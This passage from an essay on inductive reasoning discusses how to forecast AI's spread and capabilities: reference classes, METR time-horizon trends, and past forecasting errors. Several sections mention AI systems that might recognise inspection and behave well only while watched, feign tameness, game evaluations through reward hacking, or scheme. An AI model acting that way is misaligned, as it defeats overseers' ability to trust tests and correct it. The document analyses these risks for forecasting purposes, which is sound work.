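Forecasters sometimes recommend "the outside view", which means predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the new one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, accepts this only when there is just one defensible reference class and the new case is as similar to the cases in that class as they are to each other. Christmas shopping meets both conditions. This year's shopping differs from last year's no more than last year's differed from that of the year before.

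The tunnel fails the first condition, as do most forecasts that people argue about. The condition is a sensible test of whether a record can settle the matter without further argument. It seems too strict as a test of whether a record is evidence at all, since the city would be foolish to ignore either rate.

### Local facts in place of a universal rule

Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones. For example, "Some samples of bismuth melted at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do" has the same form as "Some samples of wax melted at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do." Only the argument about bismuth is good, because bismuth is an element and samples of the same element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

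On Norton's theory, facts like these license an induction, and they hold only in particular domains, so "all inductive inference is local". The word "generally" matters because some elements exist in several forms with different properties, as carbon does in diamond and graphite. The chemist therefore takes a small risk that bismuth is one of them. She can reduce the risk by investigating, and the more facts she learns, the more inductions she can make.

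The theory works well on the earlier examples. Emeralds owe their colour to traces of metals such as chromium, and the date on which a miner finds a stone does not affect its chemistry, so we may project "green" and not "grue". In the contractor example, the city should find out what makes tunnels late. If the usual cause is unexpected rock, the contractor's record of finishing offices on time is weak evidence that it will finish a tunnel on time.

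Norton thinks that the problem of induction cannot arise on this theory, because Hume aimed his argument at universal rules. Critics reply that it returns as a regress. We know only from experience that samples of an element share a melting point, so that fact needs an induction to support it, which needs further facts, and so on. Thomas Kelly noticed in 2010 that Norton sometimes requires the facts behind an inference only to be true, and sometimes requires us to know them. Requiring knowledge starts the regress, but if truth is enough, someone who has never heard of elements reasons about bismuth as well as a chemist does.

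Norton answers that the regress looks fatal only if we assume that knowledge must rest on bare observation. He holds that the findings of a mature science support one another in all directions. This describes chemistry well, but it is an incomplete answer to Hume, because a sceptic can still ask why mutual support among beliefs about the past should be evidence about the future. For someone who already trusts experience, it is better advice than any rule in this section, because she can use it to work out what to investigate.

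Another objection is that facts do not settle everything. *The Facts of the Matter* argues that central disputes about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. Two engineers may agree about every test of a bridge and still disagree about how many tests to require before opening it.

### AI as a normal technology

People who disagree about the future of AI often disagree about what to compare it with. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares it with earlier general-purpose technologies. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. It contrasts this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. It presents the view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

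Their prediction depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people change what they do to suit the new possibilities. He stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that we cannot learn whether products are useful by evaluating a model.

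Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their main precedent for delay. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings and trained their workers to make use of a motor on every machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators and managers want proof that it is reliable.

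This is a much better argument than "earlier technologies spread slowly, so AI will too", because it is based on causes of the delay, and we can check whether they are still present. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis still has to train its doctors, satisfy its regulator and settle who is liable for errors, however good the model is. The argument is weaker where those causes are weaker. For example, a programmer can start using a new model in an afternoon, on a computer she already owns.

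The class is small and varied. Economists disagree about which technologies belong to it, and the internet spread much faster than electricity did. Other writers put AI in a different class. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, treat AI as a social technology and criticise writers who describe artificial general intelligence as if it were alchemy.

### The differences that critics name

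Under Yudkowsky's second condition, Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on the record only if AI resembles electricity and the internet at least as much as those two resemble each other. Their critics deny that it does and point to particular differences.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, calls its disagreement with them "paradigmatic". It expects that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It thinks the loop would produce models so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

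Earlier technologies offer a partial precedent, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But people still did much of the work, and their speed limited the pace. If AI systems took over nearly all of the research, human speed would no longer be the limit. They might also do some of the work of fitting AI into a business, which would weaken the comparison with factories. Other limits could remain, such as the length of clinical trials or managers' reluctance to change. The difference between AI and earlier technologies is therefore relevant, and how much it matters depends on what share of the research AI systems do and what still slows the rest.

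Another difference is that an AI system can pursue a goal. Engineers can learn about boilers by inspecting them because a boiler works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, and can tell when someone is inspecting it, might behave differently under inspection. In *Import AI 431*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the company's model Sonnet 4.5, and that the tool sometimes seemed to act as though it were aware that it was a tool.

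Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control by giving a system power only after it has proved reliable where little is at stake. Institutions normally come to trust new machines and employees this way. The method works less well if the system can tell when little is at stake, because a system with bad aims might then behave as well as one with good aims. Its record, like the chicken's 99 meals, would be poor evidence of what comes next. Clark's observation is evidence that models are becoming able to tell, but not that they use this ability to hide bad aims.

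Some of the replies are weaker. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence about how fast hospitals will adopt AI.

### Coffee and other false alarms

Some people make a cruder comparison, arguing that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a good version of this argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024) and did not find one. He thought the argument as it stands is like claiming that AI is a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

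Perhaps the example is meant to remind us of many false alarms. Alexander replied that people have also taken many dangers too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. For the argument to work, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done so or could.

He also saw that it matters how the arguer found the example. Suppose there have been 100 famous alarms, and we want to know whether 90 of them were false or only 10. If we draw one at random and it turns out to have been false, that result is nine times as probable if 90 were false as if 10 were. But a person who goes looking for a false alarm will find one in either case, so his example has a likelihood ratio of 1. Coffee is also not a clear example of a false alarm, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander thinks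 they did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander noticed that he had admired an argument of the same form on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's argument is that experts were wrong then, so they may also be wrong when they call superintelligent AI impossible. Alexander concluded that such an example can refute only someone who claims to be certain, and few people do.

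A list of false alarms has one modest use, which is to help judge how strongly widespread fear counts as evidence. If a person fears AI only because many other people do, she should consider how often widespread fears have come true. But once she has a specific argument about how AI could cause harm, past false alarms about coffee don't help her judge that argument.

### The fund that always paid

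Yudkowsky's dialogue considers a better kind of record, one of the same thing we want to predict. A spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" points out that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman and withdrew two years later got back 144 per cent of their money, a gain of 20 per cent a year. He says that expecting the same for the next investors is empiricism, and he dismisses all doubts as theory. An epistemologist replies that expecting future payments to match past ones also goes beyond what anyone has observed. Bankman may be investing well or paying old investors with new investors' money, and both hypotheses predict the payments so far.

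A scientist in the dialogue still feels that simple continuation is the more empirical forecast. The epistemologist asks whether Bankman will keep paying after a nuclear war, and the scientist says no, because we have observed the fund only in present conditions. But that answer requires a view about which conditions matter, and the epistemologist can reply that we have observed only the phase in which a swindler attracts deposits. The epistemologist accepts that simple continuation is wise for the mass of an electron, where we know of no smaller parts and no other relevant evidence.

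Yudkowsky then applies this to AI. Present models may be too weak to plan against anyone. Later models may be clever enough to show developers what they want to see, and even later ones may be able to win a conflict. If so, the fact that no AI has destroyed us yet is a poor reason to expect that none will.

The general point is right and close to Hume's claim that every inference from experience assumes something the experience does not contain. The comparison with fraud is weaker. As some readers objected, an investor who looked at all the evidence would soon suspect Bankman, because many swindlers have promised steady high returns and very few honest funds have delivered them. We have no such history of superintelligent systems. The later stages in Yudkowsky's account are a hypothesis, and the dialogue offers little evidence for them beyond their plausibility.

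Readers also argued about whether anyone reasons like the spokesperson. In a later review on LessWrong, the forum where the dialogue appeared, one reader reported finding nobody who did. Another suggested Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence needed to support its title.

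The first reader answered that Barnett and colleagues do engage with theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI systems may have alien drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness in ordinary use. Barnett and colleagues reason that misbehaviour would then look alien, but they find that it looks mostly human. They are right to look for an observation that one hypothesis makes more probable than the other. The reader doubted both steps, because an alien mind would still use human language to persuade people, and some observed behaviour is strange. If he is right, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than Barnett and colleagues suppose, but evidence can now affect the dispute.

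Their complaint about unfalsifiable stories also has some force. If good behaviour is just as probable from a scheming system as from an honest one, it is not evidence either way, so someone who explains it away like this has to find support for the fear of scheming elsewhere. Yudkowsky is right, though, that a theory is not more credible merely because it is easier to refute. The claim that a coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, and we should not believe it of every coin we pick up.

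### "This time might be different"

Stove did not discuss these disputes or propose a rule for them, but his argument about bare possibility suggests one. In any inductive argument, the next case might be different, so that possibility alone is no reason for doubt. Someone who doubts a conclusion because the next case is different should name the difference and give evidence that it matters. In symbols, if d describes the difference, they need some reason to think that P(h | e and d) is lower than P(h | e).

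The rule needs two qualifications. First, like Stove's argument, it protects a forecast only if the record supported that forecast. Someone who doubts Bankman does not have to prove that next year will differ from last year, because either an honest fund or a fraudulent one could have made last year's payments. Second, we sometimes have evidence of a difference that we cannot name. If one in five long-running patterns in some trade breaks every year, usually for reasons that nobody foresaw, that rate is evidence about the world and a good reason for caution.

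The rule also allows precautions. A homeowner buys fire insurance without thinking that her house is more likely to burn than her neighbours'. A small probability of a very large loss can justify the expense, but she should not inflate the probability to justify it.

An optimist might argue that AI will need decades to change hospitals because electricity needed decades to change factories. To answer this, a critic needs to name a relevant difference, not just say that AI might be different. For example, factory owners had to install wiring and rebuild, which was part of the delay, whereas hospitals already have computers. This difference is a reason to expect a shorter delay, but not to expect none, because training, regulation and liability remain. If the critic adds that AI systems will soon do the training and the paperwork themselves, he needs evidence that they can, and that hospitals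 and regulators will let them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for pessimism about AI by comparing its training with natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but still produced people who use contraception. They infer that training a system to be helpful may likewise produce one that wants something else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that developers, unlike natural selection, can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better comparison and thinks that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, though this might not hold at levels of ability far beyond ours.

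Breeders turned wolves into dogs that are safe around children, which is evidence that his difference matters. This weakens the pessimist's argument but does not refute it, because she can point to another difference. A puppy cannot work out what the breeder is selecting for and pretend to be tame until the selection is over. If an AI system could do that, breeding would be a poor guide to it. We would have to study how AI systems behave to find out whether any of them do this.

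## Extrapolating technological trends to AI capabilities

The simplest forecast about a technology is that it will keep improving at its past rate. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and chip makers who planned for the next doubling were usually right. Many people now make such forecasts about AI systems.

### What a trend forecast assumes

When we extrapolate a technological trend, we assume that the measure of progress will stay the same, that the causes of past progress will continue, and that the technology is not yet close to its limits. We make similar assumptions if we expect a runner who has taken two minutes off her ten-kilometre time in each of the last three years to take off another two next year. We assume that the course will be the same length, that she will keep training as she has, and that she is not yet close to the fastest time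 her body allows.

AI capabilities are particularly hard to measure. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that one more degree Celsius always adds the same amount of heat, whereas a small increase in a test score may reflect a very large one in ability. We can still forecast the score, but a steady rise in it may not mean a steady rise in what AI systems can do.

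Limits are hard to detect in advance because growth that will level off often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which at first looks just like exponential growth. If x is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached and L is the ceiling, the logistic value is x / (1 + x/L). Suppose that the length of task an AI system can complete will level off at 100 hours. At 5 hours, it will be only 5 per cent below the exponential curve, far too little for present measurements to detect. At 50 hours, it will be half the exponential value.

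Sometimes we know of a limit without seeing it in the data. Engineers may keep finding cheaper ways to build coal-fired power stations, but the electricity will never cost less to produce than the coal they burn.

### Tests on earlier technologies

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) defines the two most tested rules for extrapolating costs. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as the cost of Ford's Model T did for a while.

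Wright's law and Moore's law agree as long as production grows exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and a doubling takes three years, the cost falls by 20 per cent every three years, as Moore's law also predicts. But if the factories stop expanding, each further doubling will take longer than the last. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall more and more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that it will fall as fast as before. Past data can therefore fit both laws equally well without showing what will happen when production stops growing.

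Researchers test such rules by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 with 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law produced the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind". Nagy's team measured errors on a logarithmic scale and found that the square root of the error grew linearly, typically by 2.5 per cent for each year of the forecast. If the square root starts near zero, doubling the length of a forecast makes the error about four times as large.

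Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost records for 53 technologies and went further into how errors grow. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock that partly carries over into the next year. If we ignore the carry-over, the size of the errors is easy to work out. Let σ be the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes from which we estimate the rate, and τ the number of years ahead. The expected squared error is

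σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate, which recurs in every year of the forecast. If the rate is estimated from five past changes, the typical forecast error is about 1.1σ after one year, 3.2σ after five, 5.5σ after ten and 10σ after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond found that their full formula described the errors in their hindcasts well. After rescaling, the errors for many technologies and forecast lengths followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate beforehand how wrong she is likely to be, which is more useful than a single best guess.

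A newer test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the errors of the two rules directly. Wright's law did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases the two errors had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the rules adds little reason to trust a forecast.

These studies are good evidence that extrapolation can work, but weaker evidence for forecasts about AI. Costs can be measured in inflation-adjusted dollars throughout, whereas AI tests have no such constant unit. The records also probably favour technologies that kept improving, since people seldom collect decades of prices for a product that failed early.

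### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs each AI system about six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

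A five-hour horizon does not mean the system works for five hours, since AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. It also does not mean the system can do half of everything a person does in five hours, because most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR designed them to be self-contained and automatically scorable.

METR fits an exponential trend to the horizons because straight-line and hyperbolic trends fitted much worse for models released between 2019 and March 2025. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential. But early logistic growth also looks exponential, so the absence of a slowdown so far is little evidence of how far off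 one is.

### One year ahead from one dataset

In January 2026, METR (2026) released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The highest horizon in the new table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, which differ in where the fit begins. We can use each to project the 320 minutes forward by 365 days:

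| Fit begins | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from 170 to 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

The forecasts that start from 320 minutes differ by a factor of almost five, only because of the starting year. The slowest trend leads to tasks that take a person about half a working week, and the fastest to tasks that take more than two weeks. If we also allow for the uncertainty about Opus 4.5, the forecasts range from 10 to 211 hours.

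Neither a long record nor a short one is always better for forecasting. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error is proportional to the square root of τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. For a forecast three years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 4.5 with six past changes and 7.5 with two, so the typical error is about 30 per cent larger with the short record. But this assumes that the underlying rate never changed. If it changed in 2024, the older data will mislead us about the current rate.

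Some evidence suggests that it did change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures clearly accelerated around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 can therefore point to a relevant difference from earlier years, at least for programming and mathematics. But METR re-estimated only 14 models, two of them from 2023, so the fastest trend is based on at most 12 models.

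The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's old set, the horizon of Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which gives a one-year forecast of about 49 hours. The new set gives 93 hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty, and found that they lowered its estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5.

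In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the values in METR's data file as of October. In that file, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, 8 per cent less than in January, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6. Anthropic released the two models a little over ten weeks apart. Starting from 4.9 hours, the three trends would have predicted about 6, 7 and 9 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured value is above all three predictions, but its wide interval includes them all.

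### What happened above 16 hours

By early 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In the table, all the one-year forecasts that start from 320 minutes are above 16 hours, so METR's tasks could not show which was right.

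If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is hard to estimate. That length lies beyond most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. For the rest, it relied on estimates of how long a person would need.

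AI systems sometimes get high scores without doing the task, which adds to the uncertainty. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs and has several people review them before it finalizes the scores. When a model fails only a handful of long tasks, counting a few more runs as failures can greatly lower its estimated time horizon.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

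This suggests that part of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes, came from crossing an easy stretch. That stretch doesn't explain all of the growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though the rate is rough because it is based on two models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human times, including those that result from ignoring failed attempts. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would change every model's horizon by the same proportion.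 It would shift the forecast date for reaching a given task length by about five months, assuming a doubling time of 130.8 days.

The estimated doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished sooner than less skilled people, making the recorded times for hard tasks too short compared with those for easy ones, and the trend would understate how fast AI has improved. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

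METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The update is evidence against a general slowdown in 2026. But METR changed the tasks again, so comparing its new horizons with the January forecasts takes some care.

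### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks have complete instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs also involve unclear requests, other people, and results that nobody can score automatically. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The November update included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests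 into one number.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam considers such figures a serious problem for the forecasts. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

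OpenAI's doubled success rate and Naam's slow growth are compatible. Fitting the kind of curve that METR uses to OpenAI's four percentages gives rough time horizons. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 130 in October, doubling roughly every five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though these figures are much less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used in the calculation. Even so, the pattern makes sense if the agents now complete many long tasks they used to fail, but still fail many short ones.

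Whether the 50 or 80 per cent time horizon matters more depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. A researcher who can tell in a minute whether a program works may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, but someone who would need a day to find the mistake may not want to use one even if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. METR found very similar trends at both success rates on its own tasks, so a forecaster would not have learned from them that the two trends might diverge in real work.

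The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the models improved. OpenAI's figures understate the improvement if staff started giving agents harder work of the same length, and overstate it if staff learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

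A gap between AI performance on tests and on real work would not matter much to a long-range forecast if both improved at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's middle rate, performance on real work would lag by a little under two years. If it improves more slowly than performance on tests, the lag will grow. Naam thinks this is happening, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to settle it.

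### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. Early in 2026, a METR researcher predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The researcher's post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that this forecast already assumed faster progress than the trend from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. METR soon measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the researcher concluded, with most of the year left, that the forecast was much too conservative.

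Another trend broke within months. Researchers had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to measure how well models solve problems without first writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that the time horizon for such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The forecast was too low despite being based on seven years of data, although the new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test problems.

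Forecasts of very fast progress in 2025, by contrast, were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August of that year, because companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50 per cent faster than before, without any very large jumps.

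The AI Futures Project had published a more detailed forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. After GPT-5 was released, commenters in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), compared the model with the scenario. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85 per cent by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and that the best score was about 75. Another read the scenario's curve as implying an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times that by then.

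But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026. If the commenter read the curve correctly, *AI 2027* was off by months on this date, and the test that seemed to refute it in August mostly showed how uneven progress can be from one release to the next.

Assessments of *AI 2027* now vary with what is measured. Naam finds that the real research tasks AI can do are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicts. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI's speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate of about 2. Greenblatt's expectation therefore seems to have been too low, though a year earlier progress had fallen short of the fastest forecasts he took seriously.

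These examples show that the direction of a recent forecasting error is a poor guide to the direction of the next, but they don't give us an average error, as the hindcasts did for 53 technologies. People are more likely to write about a forecast that failed strikingly than one that was roughly right, so a list of famous failures makes forecasters look worse than they are.

### Disputed causes of continued growth

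A trend continues only if something keeps causing it. AI companies have increased the computing power they use for training, found better methods, and lately begun to use AI systems in their own research. People who agree about the past trend can make different forecasts because they disagree about how much each of these changes contributed to it.

Growth through spending has a limit. If a company spends $10 billion a year and doubles its budget annually, after ten years its annual budget will exceed $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Computing centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections can take years to build even when the money is available. If progress depends on spending as costs depend on production in Wright's law, progress will slow when spending does, even if the graph has shown no slowdown until then.

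The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that part of the recent growth had a temporary cause, the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's computing, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The post therefore predicts that the fast trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will be a sizeable share of spending. The argument is good because it identifies a cause and roughly when that cause will weaken. METR's November update does not show a general slowdown, but the forecast also covers 2027, which has not begun.

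Research by AI systems could offset these limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called this figure very uncertain. If the pace did double and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

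Naam gives two other explanations. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. He also points out that Anthropic had been behind its rivals, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the leaders. METR's estimate of the role of computing is more credible because METR had internal data that the economists lacked. But METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

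Outsiders can do little to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is helping.

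Estimates by individual researchers are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. OpenAI's agents also do some parts of research much better than others. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. The Russian article adds that, according to OpenAI's specialists, people still supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra models.

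Some forecasters now extrapolate the acceleration itself. If a loop of recursive self-improvement has begun, the pace of progress could double repeatedly. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the study. Each improvement might also be harder to find than the last, in which case some of the gain in research speed would only maintain the old pace of progress.

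Such a forecast rests on much less evidence than METR's time horizons, which draw on models released over several years by several companies. The forecast extends a single rough estimate of how much progress sped up at one company over about a year. Comparing companies over the next few years would help show whether AI or spending is responsible for most of the acceleration. If AI is, progress should stay fast at companies that use it heavily even after their spending levels off, whereas if spending is, their progress should slow soon afterwards.

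## Predicting the behaviour of a new AI system from tests and predecessors

If the trend in time horizons continues, AI models will soon complete tasks that take a skilled person weeks. That would not show whether they will stay within their instructions while they work, because what a system can do is different from what it tends to do. A locksmith's neighbours, for example, trust her because she does not open their doors uninvited, even though she could open most of them.

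A few successes are enough to show that a model has an ability, since a model that has written a working program can write one. A tendency is how often a model behaves in a certain way, so we need many observations to estimate it, and the rate may change with the situation. More training can steadily improve a model's abilities while its conduct gets better in some respects and worse in others.

Ability does affect conduct in one way, because a system cannot misuse a skill it lacks. Suppose an earlier model never broke into another company's computers. If it did not know how, its record would be clean whatever its inclinations, and would be no evidence that a more skilled successor will hold back.

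Predictions about conduct also differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. Suppose a hospital has tested an AI model on summarising patients' notes and found no serious errors. It might predict any of these:

- The same model will do equally well on next month's notes.
- The same model will do equally well on letters from insurers.
- The developer's next model will do equally well on the notes.

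All three predictions are conclusions of inductive arguments. In the one about next month's notes, the system and its use stay the same. In the other two, either the use or the system changes, so the hospital also needs a reason to think that the change does not matter.

### The same system in the same use

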